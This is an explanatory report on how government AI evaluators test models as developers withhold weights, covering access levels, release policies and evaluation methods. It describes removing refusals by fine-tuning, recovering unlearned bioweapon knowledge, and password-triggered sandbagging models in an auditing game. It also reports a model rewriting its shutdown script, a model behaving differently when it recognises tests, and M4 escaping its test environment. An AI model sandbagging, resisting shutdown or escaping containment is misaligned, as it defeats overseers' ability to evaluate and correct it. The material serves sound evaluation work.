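# Government access to AI models for testing when developers stop releasing weights

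## Model weights, closed models and government testing

Several governments run laboratories that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. If a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that the model learned in training, a government can download them and test the model on its own computers without asking anyone. If the developer keeps the weights private, thorough testing requires the developer's agreement or a law that compels the developer to provide access.

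### Weights and how developers release them

An AI model today is a neural network, which is a large mathematical function, built in layers, that turns an input such as a typed question into an output such as an answer. The weights are the adjustable numbers in that function, and a large model has billions of them. At the start of training, the model produces nonsense. Training software gives it an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Almost everything the finished model can do comes from the resulting weights.

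Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by over 100 experts (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). But each model is a set of files that are easy to copy. Anyone with these files and enough computing power can run the model, or change how it behaves by training it further on their own examples, which is called fine-tuning.

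A developer releases an open-weight model by putting its weights on a hosting site such as Hugging Face, where anyone can download them. Publication is effectively permanent, because the site can remove the files but not the copies people have already saved. The developer also loses control of the model's safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop it from helping with harmful tasks. Filters and monitoring usually run as separate programs on the developer's servers, so a downloaded copy works without them. Training a model to refuse changes the weights themselves, but fine-tuning can undo it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects several experiments that show this, including one in which Lermen and colleagues reversed the safety training of Meta's open-weight Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing.

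The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and gives customers hosted access, which means they use the model on servers that belong to the developer or a partner. They reach it through an app or an API, a programming interface that lets a customer's own software send requests and receive answers. Customers do not control these servers, so the developer can log or block their requests, close their accounts, or swap in a different version of the model.

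The degree of access varies among both closed and open-weight models. Bengio and colleagues place models that outsiders cannot use at all, such as Google's Flamingo, at one end of the range. Anthropic offered Claude 4 through an API. OpenAI gave more access to GPT-5 by letting customers fine-tune it on OpenAI's servers without receiving the weights. Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are open-weight.

Most open-weight models are not open source, though people often call them that. Open-source software comes with its human-readable code, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it with few conditions. Most developers of open-weight models publish neither the training code nor the training data, and Meta's Llama licences restrict what users may do. A tester who has only the weights can still run and alter the model, but will struggle to find out whether the test questions were in its training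 data, which would inflate its score.

### What a test involves

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards work. To test whether a model could carry out a cyberattack, for example, a government's evaluators might build a small imitation network with deliberate security flaws and hide a string of characters, the "flag", on one of the machines. They connect the model to software that lets it type commands and tell it to find the flag. They run the task many times, count the successes, and move on to a harder network. Security trainers use the same kind of exercise, called capture the flag, to teach people.

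A model that never finds the flag scores zero, whatever the reason for the failure. It may lack the skill. It may have refused because its developer trained it to turn down anything that looks like hacking, or a filter on the developer's servers may have cut the attempt short. The evaluators may have given it poor instructions or tools. The model may also have been sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below its ability on a test.

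Much of an evaluator's work therefore goes into elicitation, which means getting the model to show its full capability through better prompts, better tools or further training. To deal with refusals, evaluators want a reduced-safeguard version, a copy of the model with its refusals or filters weakened. They can make one themselves if the weights are open, but the developer of a closed model has to supply it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that when evaluators have only the public version of a closed model, the safeguards can hide what the model can do, and limits on the number of requests may prevent enough attempts for a statistically meaningful result. Either problem can lead to a false negative, where a test misses a dangerous ability the model has.

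Evaluators test the safeguards separately. For this test, they want the model's filters and refusals switched on, as customers would encounter them, and they try to trick the model into attacking the network. If a model is very capable of such attacks but its safeguards block these attempts, its safety depends on the safeguards staying in place.

What evaluators can see and change limits how far they can take either test. The usual terms for this access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) gives the definitions that most later work follows.

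**Black-box access** means that evaluators can choose a model's inputs and see its outputs. In the cyberattack test, they give the model its task and read the commands it types. Charnock and colleagues still count access as black-box when the developer reveals the model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before answering. That reasoning can help evaluators tell whether the model refused a task or was unable to do it.

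**Grey-box access** adds some information from inside the model, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word, which can make testing much more informative. If only one command will open the target machine, and the model would type it in one attempt out of a hundred, ten attempts will all miss about 90% of the time (0.99^10 ≈ 0.90), and the evaluators would probably record a failure. If they can read the probabilities at the step where the command is due, they can calculate the 1% directly. That chance matters when an attacker can try thousands of times.

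**White-box access** is full access to the system. Evaluators can inspect the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate values the network computes while producing an answer. They can compute gradients, which measure how the output would change if any number in the computation changed slightly, and use them to search automatically for inputs that defeat the safeguards. They can also fine-tune the model. In the running example, they could train away its refusals, train it on hacking exercises to bring out dormant skill, and then test it on the imitation network again.

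Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access to it, but evaluators can also use white-box methods without possessing the weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, which lets evaluators run any process they like on a model but not copy its parameters. They also describe "outside-the-box" access to the developer's documents, training data, code and internal test results. A cooperative developer of a closed model could provide this access, which does not come with published weights. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of closed models often get only black-box access, limited technical information, and days rather than weeks to do their work.

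### Who does the testing

The American body has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the name on much of its published work. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). NIST's web page for the centre is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations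 of national-security risks. Its stated priorities are cyberattacks, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses the models of "adversary" countries.

Britain's counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute on 14 February 2025, in the press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, and it is now part of the Cabinet Office. AISI's *About* page lists a budget of £66 million a year and a technical staff of more than 100, who test leading systems before and after launch. Ten days after the renaming, a minister told Parliament that the institute would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed" (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

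Unlike CAISI and UK AISI, the EU AI Office is a regulator. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the parts of the EU's AI Act that apply to general-purpose models. The Commission's *European AI Office* page lists more than 125 staff, though they also work on matters such as research funding and innovation policy. Since 2 August 2026 the Office has had enforcement powers that the other two bodies were not set up with. The Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that these include the power to request access to a model for evaluation.

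Private evaluators work alongside these bodies. The best known is probably METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI systems. It relies on donations and takes no money from AI companies, though they give it free access to their models. It also receives funding from UK AISI and has a small technical contract with the EU AI Office.

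### Testing with and without permission

Anyone can test an open-weight model without permission. A government can download it, remove its refusals, and run a cyberattack test ten thousand times on its own machines without telling anyone. Other laboratories can repeat the test on an identical copy years later. Casper and colleagues observe that most academic work on evaluating AI systems has used models whose parameters, data and methods were openly available.

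The drawback of this kind of testing is that it usually begins on or after the day of release, when the files are already on other people's computers. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, for example, concerned a model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released with open weights on 16 June 2026, according to NIST. An alarming result at that stage can still help the people who defend computer networks, or discourage a government department from using the model, but it cannot stop the release. A developer can invite evaluators in before publishing the weights, which Bengio and colleagues list among the ways to reduce the risks of open models, but the evaluators then depend on an invitation, just as they would with a closed model.

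Testing a closed model in depth requires the developer's permission or legal compulsion. But it can begin before release, so if the model breaks into the imitation network too easily, the developer can still strengthen the filters, restrict who may use it, or hold it back. The American agreements cover evaluations both before and after public release, and by May 2026 CAISI had them with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, as reported in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

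Once a closed model is on sale, a government can test it, though not in depth, by opening an account like any other customer and running its capture-the-flag tasks through the API. This is a black-box test of the product with its safeguards on. It is subject to any limits the developer sets on customers, and the developer may be able to see the testing. Some models are closed only at first. For example, NIST records that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and published its weights later.

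The best models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already closed before the recent retreat from publishing weights. In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight releases since GPT-2 in 2019, but it kept GPT-5 closed. Governments already needed these companies' consent to test their best models in depth.

The change mainly concerns Meta and several Chinese companies, which used to publish their best models. Their models are not far behind leading closed models. On cyberattack tests, AISI found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months. When such a developer stops publishing, governments lose a form of testing that never depended on good relations with the company,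 and they may have no replacement ready. The five companies in the Axios report of May 2026 included neither Meta nor any Chinese developer.

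## Which developers are withholding weights, and how

In June 2026 at least seven Chinese developers were releasing highly capable models with open weights, according to *Red Lines* (2026), an American report on the security risks of Chinese AI. Meta had long done the same with its Llama models. But during 2026 Meta and several of the Chinese companies began to hold something back. Some published their weights late, or weakened a model's dangerous skills before publishing it. Others sold access through an API, kept a model inside their own apps, or reserved the full version for users in one country. How much a government can test without the developer's help depends on the method, and ranges from almost everything to almost nothing.

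### Delayed weights

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks. It said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company needed time to test and strengthen its controls. In the meantime, Z.ai gave access only to selected security partners, in environments it controlled. Z.ai had trained the model to find and exploit flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding known vulnerabilities, beating Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which tests turning a real vulnerability into a working attack, it trailed only those two among the models Z.ai tested.

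A delay like this does little more than postpone outside evaluation. A foreign government that was not among the partners had to wait, but it could then run every test on GLM-5.3 that it could run on earlier open-weight models. By December, *MiniMax unveils M4, claiming multimodal frontier-level AI built for constrained hardware* (Paul, 2026) listed GLM-5.3 among the open models. Z.ai acknowledged that the two-week delay was also its last chance to control how people would use the model.

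MiniMax, another Chinese developer, has announced that it will delay releasing the weights of its flagship model, M4, but has not set a release date. It launched M4 on 4 December 2026 through an API and its own coding product. It plans to publish the weights after internal and third-party safety evaluations, which it hopes to finish within weeks, according to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026). If the evaluations go badly, MiniMax could presumably decide not to publish the weights at all. Until it publishes them, governments can test M4 only as they would any other closed model.

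MiniMax released M2 and M2.5 under permissive open-source licences, then kept their successor, M2.7, closed in the spring of 2026. ciw.news' *MiniMax closes its weights as China’s open-source era fades* presented this as part of a wider change, but MiniMax later opened M2.7, as Liao describes in *Inside MiniMax’s Global AI Platform Experiment*. A model that launches without weights may still become an open-weight model, so a count of closed launches will overstate how many models stay closed.

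### Weights with some capabilities removed

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November. The company had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. This precaution is built into every downloaded copy, unlike a filter on the developer's servers.

Governments can test the published Kimi K3.1 Pro as thoroughly as any other open-weight model. In one useful experiment, evaluators could fine-tune the model on hacking exercises to restore the missing skill, record how its score rises, and work out what the same training would cost an attacker. Moonshot's precaution would offer little protection if a day of cheap training restored the skill, but it would be worth copying if that took months of work and data that are hard to find. Evaluators can't run this experiment through an ordinary API.

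MiniMax said it had restricted some capabilities in the public version of M4 and would offer them only to a small number of "compliant" research institutions in China, according to Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*. In MiniMax's own tests, M4 broke peer-reviewed cryptographic schemes that nobody had publicly broken before, found many unknown, high-severity flaws in open-source code, and chained vulnerabilities together to escape its test environment and attack the company's infrastructure. CoinLab's *MiniMax weakens M4 cyber skills, keeps cipher-cracking MIM internal* (2026) describes the stronger version as a "cyber edition" for vetted institutions.

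If MiniMax publishes the M4 weights as planned, foreign governments will be able to examine the weakened model in full, but not the unweakened cyber edition unless MiniMax or one of the chosen institutions gives them access. A hacking score for the public M4 will therefore be a minimum estimate of what MiniMax's technology can do. Foreign evaluators could raise that estimate by fine-tuning the public model, but they would not have the cyber edition to compare the result with. Chinese authorities are better placed because institutions under their jurisdiction will have the cyber edition.

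### Closed models with a public API

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November 2026 but did not release its weights. The company claimed that the model rivals those of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (November 2026). Alibaba still releases some weights, and in early December it published those of a smaller relative, Qwen4-35B-A3B. Evaluators can learn something about the Qwen4 family from the small model, such as how easily fine-tuning removes its refusals, but they cannot assume that the flagship is no better at hacking or biology.

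Z.ai has also mixed the two approaches. Before GLM-5.3, it released GLM-5 Turbo as a proprietary model. ciw.news attributes such decisions to commercial motives. Free models helped Chinese companies attract developers who might otherwise have used OpenAI or Anthropic, but a company that has already won those customers has less reason to let them run its best model without paying.

The commercial argument can also favour openness. The Next Web, reporting on a call by Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, to keep frontier AI open to all, points out that the company's models have spread around the world because they are free. Tang's side also argues on security grounds that many independent people find a system's flaws faster than a small team inside one company. After Washington restricted a frontier model, a hundred cybersecurity experts argued in an open letter that attackers would get capable models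 anyway and that the ban mainly hurt defenders.

A government can run black-box tests on a model like Qwen4-Max through an ordinary API account, but if the developer is foreign, the government has to decide which questions it is willing to send. A British or American laboratory that tests a model's knowledge of biological weapons through a Chinese company's API puts its questions on that company's servers. The questions may be sensitive, and the developer could train a later model on them. A laboratory that has downloaded the weights can run the tests on its own computers, without sending the questions to anyone.

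### Models inside the developer's own products

On 8 April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new research unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and did not publish the weights. Kahn judged it even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals (*Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, 2026). At launch the public could use it only through the Meta AI app and website, and Meta planned to add it to WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and its smart glasses. Meta gave selected partners a private preview of an API and said it hoped to open-source future versions.

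Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has cited biological risk as a reason for withholding Muse Spark's weights. Meta's published safety results give only indirect support for this. On one benchmark, Muse Spark refused 98% of the requests that the benchmark's designers judged potentially helpful to someone developing a bioweapon. That is a good score for its safeguards, but the risk of publishing the weights depends on how much the model could help once someone had trained the refusals away, which the score does not measure. To check Wang's reason, a government would need the weights or a version with reduced safeguards from Meta.

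Meta also had a commercial reason to withhold the weights. If it had released them, anyone could have run Muse Spark, or built a competing product on it, without paying Meta. In June 2025 Meta had paid $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in Wang's company, Scale AI, and it had committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing infrastructure. Its previous model, Llama 4, had been a public disappointment. The biological and commercial reasons could both have contributed, and the public record does not show which mattered more.

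At launch, a government without Meta's help could do very little with Muse Spark beyond typing questions into the app and reading the answers. Its staff could not connect the model to their own tools and an imitation network, as in the cyberattack test described earlier, and thousands of repeated runs would have been impractical. Outsiders did test it with Meta's cooperation. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, found that Muse Spark recognised tests as tests more often than any other model Apollo had observed. Meta followed up and found early evidence that this awareness might change the model's behaviour on a small subset of alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend. Meta concluded that this was no reason to block the release, but an outsider with only the app had no good way to check that conclusion.

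MiniMax restricts access to its internal model, MIM, even more tightly. In November 2026 the company published research in which MIM found practical attacks on several experimental ciphers and solved 55 previously unsolved problems out of 94 in a public cryptography challenge. CoinLab reports that MIM has no public weights and no API, though qualified researchers can request access by email. MiniMax published the attack code, so other cryptographers can confirm that the attacks work, but they cannot find out what else MIM could break.

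### Access limited by country

A government can also decide which foreigners may use a model. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered that foreign nationals have no access to Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to a Reuters report of 8 July, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). By then the administration had lifted the controls on Fable, but Mythos was still open only to some "trusted" American organisations. Under a rule like this, a foreign testing institute needs the consent of the developer's government as well as the developer's.

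Over the previous month, the same report found, China's Ministry of Commerce had led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies about restricting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models. The talks covered both closed and open models, including unreleased ones. Officials also discussed making the leak or theft of AI technology an offence under national security law, and restricting who may fund AI start-ups. Reuters' sources said the limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear when or whether they would take effect.

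Chinese legal experts at a roundtable in May proposed three levels of control, and their proposals appeared in a journal of the Supreme People's Court. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file paperwork. More advanced technologies would go through a security review. The state would bar the most sensitive frontier models from public release or restrict them to domestic use. Mark Witzke, a US-China technology researcher quoted in the *South China Morning Post* (Shen, 2026), thought that China might conclude, as the United States had about Mythos, that its own models were too dangerous to release, "especially in open form".

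There is no public sign that Beijing had adopted any of this by early December. Chinese companies kept publishing weights through the autumn, and an academic whom Ma interviewed for the *Global Times* described the newest restrictions as "self-initiated". MiniMax's cyber edition, which only domestic institutions will receive, resembles the strictest tier in the legal experts' proposal, but MiniMax presented the restriction as its own choice. Beijing could have encouraged it privately, though nothing published shows this.

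President Xi Jinping's public statements leave both options open. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, he called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks observers who took this as a final decision in favour of open weights read too much into one line. Xi also asked for security and controllability in the speech, and the phrase "open source and openness" goes back to a Chinese AI plan of 2017, before today's language models existed. China specialists discussing the speech in DigiChina's *Forum* suggested that Xi's distinction between "inherent and secondary risks" might reflect worry about safety flaws in the models themselves.

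Webster argues that China has allowed open releases so far because they put Chinese technology into workflows around the world, help start-ups attract investment and talent, and undercut American companies' high prices. They also suit developers who lack the chips to serve all their users. Webster doubts that fear of domestic dissent would end this policy, because the state already monitors the platforms on which dissidents would have to organise. Cyberattacks on Chinese interests seem to him more likely to end it. Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, had already warned that state support for open-weight models had played a substantial role but might not continue.

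### DeepSeek's release policy

DeepSeek, whose R1 model made Chinese open-weight AI famous in January 2025, published the most detailed rules so far on releasing weights on 3 December 2026. The 12-page summary of its risk policy commits the company to open weights in general and sets conditions for its most capable models. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation such as mass deception, and loss of control over AI systems.

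DeepSeek releases models through its own website and API, and as downloadable weights, usually under the permissive MIT licence. Under the policy, DeepSeek decides on these two kinds of release separately. A model it has approved for its hosted service does not automatically qualify for publication of its weights, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains.

Before it publishes any weights, DeepSeek has to test the model in all four areas without the filters that run on its servers. Those filters can affect the results. About a week before the policy appeared, the AI safety organisation Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the company's guardrails and 12% of the time with them.

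**Comparison with other models.** DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest open-weight model available and with leading closed models that people can use through an API. It does this separately for each area, because a model with average overall scores could still be among the best at hacking. The comparison puts the model in one of three levels:

| Level | Ability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
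| --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the standard safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below leading closed models | Analyse the model against DeepSeek's "red lines", reduce the risks, consider a phased release, and get the ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | Equal to or above leading closed models | Show and document a sufficient safety margin below the red lines, and get the committee's approval |

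Suppose hacking ability were measured only by the share of test networks a model can break into, and that the best open-weight model broke into 40% and the best closed model 60%. A new DeepSeek model that broke into 35% would be L1, one at 50% would be L2, and one at 60% or more would be L3. In practice, DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and has set no fixed numerical limits.

A red line marks a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. To publish an L3 model, the company must find that the risk remaining after its precautions is far enough below that line, and keep a written internal record of the finding. If the risk is too high, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version, or remove the dangerous capability, according to *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网).

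DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from the company's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts when necessary, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). DeepSeek also requires the teams that evaluate safety to be independent of those that manage releases. But the committee is still internal and rules on the company's own products. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026), the Yicai reporter Liu Xiaojie questions whether AI companies will keep such promises when safety and commercial interests conflict.

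DeepSeek measures its models against other companies' models, so a model that counts as L3 today could be L1 in a year if other developers publish stronger weights. If they stop publishing, the open-weight models used for comparison will stay the same, and more of DeepSeek's new models will need the committee's approval. One company's decision to withhold weights could therefore make DeepSeek more likely to withhold its own.

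The main difficulty for governments is that DeepSeek plans to withhold models for the same abilities that CAISI and other government evaluators look for. An L1 model, which DeepSeek can publish most easily, is by definition weaker in every risk area than something already available for download. The L3 models, which it is most likely to withhold, are the ones a government would most want to examine. Z.ai and MiniMax likewise became cautious with GLM-5.3 and M4 because the models were good at hacking. A government that judged Chinese progress only from published weights would miss the most dangerous models and probably underestimate that progress.

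If DeepSeek keeps an L3 model on its own servers, foreign evaluators will be able to test it only with the filters on. For the behaviour that Concordia AI measured, they would have seen something like the 12% rate with filters and missed the 40% rate without them. They also could not count on seeing DeepSeek's internal analysis. The company will add a statement to each future model's documentation on the risks it evaluated and its reasons for publishing, but according to ChinaTechNews, it has not committed to releasing the full safety-margin analyses for its top models.

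### How far the move has gone

Developers published several strong models with open weights in the last months of 2026, including Kimi K3.1 Pro. The French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, in late October, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (October 2026). Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, which it offered as an American alternative to Chinese open models.

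In August, Axios reported that Chinese open-weight models were closing in on American frontier models at finding and exploiting security flaws. If developers had generally stopped releasing the weights of their best models by then, that gap should have been growing.

Several companies that used to publish their best models almost routinely now decide case by case, so a government cannot count on downloading the next one. The evidence so far does not establish a general move to closed models. Meta and Alibaba have each kept a flagship model closed. Z.ai and MiniMax have delayed weights for safety testing, and Moonshot and MiniMax have tried to limit the hacking skills of the models they offer to the public. DeepSeek has written down conditions under which it would withhold weights, but it has not yet announced a model that met them.

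## What evaluators can do with a model's weights

A government laboratory that has downloaded a model can test it in secret, keep an unchanging copy, train it further, read its internal activity and tamper with its safeguards. Someone with an ordinary API account can do little of this, though a cooperative developer can make up for much of the difference.

| Use of the weights | Through an ordinary API account | With the developer's help |
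| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep test questions secret | The developer's servers receive every question | The developer installs a copy on government machines or agrees not to keep the questions |
| Test without the developer's knowledge | Possible on a small scale, if nothing looks unusual | Not possible |
| Repeat a test on the same version | Possible until the developer changes or retires it | The developer preserves the version |
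| Train the model further | Only if the developer sells fine-tuning, and within its rules | The developer supplies a reduced-safeguard version or allows the training |
| Read internal activity | At most, some output probabilities | The developer runs the analysis or allows it remotely |
| Test whether safeguards survive alteration | Only if the developer sells fine-tuning | The developer makes or allows the alterations |

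### The argument for deeper access

In January 2024 Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access is not enough for a thorough audit, and much of the later work starts from their argument. As far as the public knew, outside audits of leading private models had relied on black-box access and a limited set of documents. If a model reads text as fragments drawn from a set of 100,000, there are 10^100 possible inputs that are only 20 fragments long, so evaluators have to guess which few are worth trying. Finding no failures therefore does not prove that the model has none. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

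White-box access lets evaluators search more efficiently for inputs that cause failures, because they can use gradients to find likely candidates. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from this kind of search. Researchers developed them on an open model, then found that they also worked on the closed ones.

Evaluators can also look for evidence that a failure is absent. To test whether a model panders to its users' politics, they can pose as liberals and conservatives and compare the answers without needing the weights, but with the weights they can also check whether the model's activations contain any trace of the user's politics. If no classifier can recover that information, the model probably isn't using it, even in conversations the evaluators never tried.

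*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) places more emphasis on the merits of black-box testing. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, and points out that it shows how a system would behave in practice, works on any kind of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. These merits are compatible with wanting deeper access. Casper and colleagues surveyed existing techniques without comparing how much evaluators find with and without it, but researchers have since run some comparisons.

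### Secrecy

Evaluators who send test questions to a developer's servers can spoil those questions for later tests, and they generally can't send classified questions about weapons to a company's commercial servers.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) avoided this problem. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on its own cloud servers, without querying Z.ai's API, so Z.ai never received the questions, which included private sets on hacking and biology. In the same assessment, CAISI used cloud API services to test the American models, and it ran at least one of its private tests on them that way. A contract can forbid a company to keep such questions, but the government then relies on the company to comply. For classified questions, the developer would probably have to install the model on a government-approved system.

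A government may want to hide the testing itself as well as the questions. A developer that recognised a government's account could serve it a better-behaved version of the model or apply stricter filters. It could also learn which abilities the government was worried about. Evaluators can open accounts under other names, but thousands of repeated hacking attempts would look unusual to the developer's monitoring. They also can't ask for a version with reduced safeguards without revealing who they are.

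Private testing on downloaded weights also has the drawback of leaving out any filters that surround the model most people use, so a government that wants to assess the developer's public service has to test that service directly. CAISI warned that tests run through Z.ai's own API might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

### Repeating a test on the same version

A developer can change a hosted model or its filters between two tests. If the second score is higher, evaluators may not know whether their methods improved or the model did. A saved copy of the weights removes this doubt. API customers can often choose a numbered version, but only until the developer retires it, and the filters may change in the meantime. A developer could solve most of this problem by promising to preserve a version and its settings for evaluators.

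Even with the weights, evaluators have to record how they ran the model. CAISI used a compressed version of GLM-5.2, which stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own users. It then reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks to check that neither the compression nor a configuration error had damaged the model. Scores on the mathematics tests were also 5–10% lower without a prompt format that Z.ai supplied.

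### Further training

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) provides the clearest experimental support for deeper access. Che, Casper and colleagues tested whether evaluators could recover knowledge that a developer had tried to remove from a model, which is called unlearning when the developer does it. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, to remove knowledge of biology that could help someone make a weapon. They saved eight versions of the model for each method and added one that other researchers had published, for a total of 65 models.

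The team then tried to bring the knowledge back with eleven techniques. Five searched for text to put in the prompt, and six altered the model's weights or activations. They measured success on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology on which guessing scores about 25%. These are the results for the best version of four of the methods, with the original model for comparison:

| Unlearning method | Score after unlearning | After the best prompt technique | After the best alteration |
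| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An evaluator who could only write prompts would have concluded that representation rerouting had worked almost perfectly, when access to the weights would have shown that nearly all of the original ability was still there. Only tamper attack resistance held up well, but it made the model much less fluent, lowering its score on a conversation test from 7.8 to 1.2 out of 10.

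The retraining was also brief, using at most 16 updates to the weights and 128 examples. A single update raised the score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. The knowledge was probably in the model already. The training examples came from biology papers, so the model could have learned something new from them, but one update seems far too little to teach it the subject.

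These results are also relevant to closed models, because attackers who can only send prompts may eventually find a better prompt than any evaluator has tried. Fine-tuning gives a cautious estimate of what that prompt could bring out. The better of two fine-tuning techniques matched or beat the best of five prompt techniques on 64 of the 65 models. AISI then supplied a private prompt technique that most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65. Che and colleagues acknowledge that all of these models derive from one small model and that others may behave differently. The experiment should therefore count as strong evidence about whether unlearning works, but as weaker evidence about how much hidden ability a leading model has.

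When evaluators can't train a closed model themselves, they usually test a version with reduced safeguards instead. For example, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases.

For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of the American models without system-level safeguards, such as separate filters, but the models were still trained to refuse some requests. CAISI also left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place, although it had the weights and could have tried to remove them. This kept the comparison even, but the tests may have understated what all the models could do.

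### Finding a model that underperforms on purpose

Sandbagging is harder to deal with than refusal because a sandbagging model appears to be trying. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether evaluators could catch it, using two teams at AISI and its research partners. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team of three or four people had to work out which were sandbagging.

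Two of the five models were sandbaggers. The red team trained one, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model they named Cedar, to imitate a much weaker Llama model unless a secret password came before the prompt. When asked to count the musical instruments in a list, Cedar correctly answered 11 with the password. Without it, Cedar answered 8, a mistake similar to the weaker model's answer of 6. The other sandbagger, Oak, underperformed only on hacking exercises. Its password was hidden in the layout of the instructions for using software tools, which unlocked its full ability when indented by two spaces instead of the usual four.

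The red team gave two of the three honest models odd behaviors to cause false alarms. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple switched languages while reasoning. The third, Yew, was a small model that the red team padded with layers that did nothing, to make it look as if it should be more capable than it was.

In the first phase, the blue team had the weights but could not train the models. Over 160 person-hours they read transcripts, varied the prompts and used probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models and wrote that Cedar, which was sandbagging, was the only one they would be confident in deploying. The probes had detected the sandbagging in Cedar, but they also responded to the double negatives, and the team did not trust the probes enough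 to rely on them.

In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They raised their estimate of the chance that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%, but still got only two of the five models right, which is worse than chance. They ran out of time before training any model on the hacking exercises, which would probably have let them catch Oak.

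Sandbagging was easier to remove than to detect, which is encouraging for governments. When the researchers trained a sandbagging model on one correct answer from the test, the model recovered its full performance. The same training sometimes improved an honest model, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. That uncertainty is acceptable to an evaluator who mainly wants to know how dangerous a model could be.

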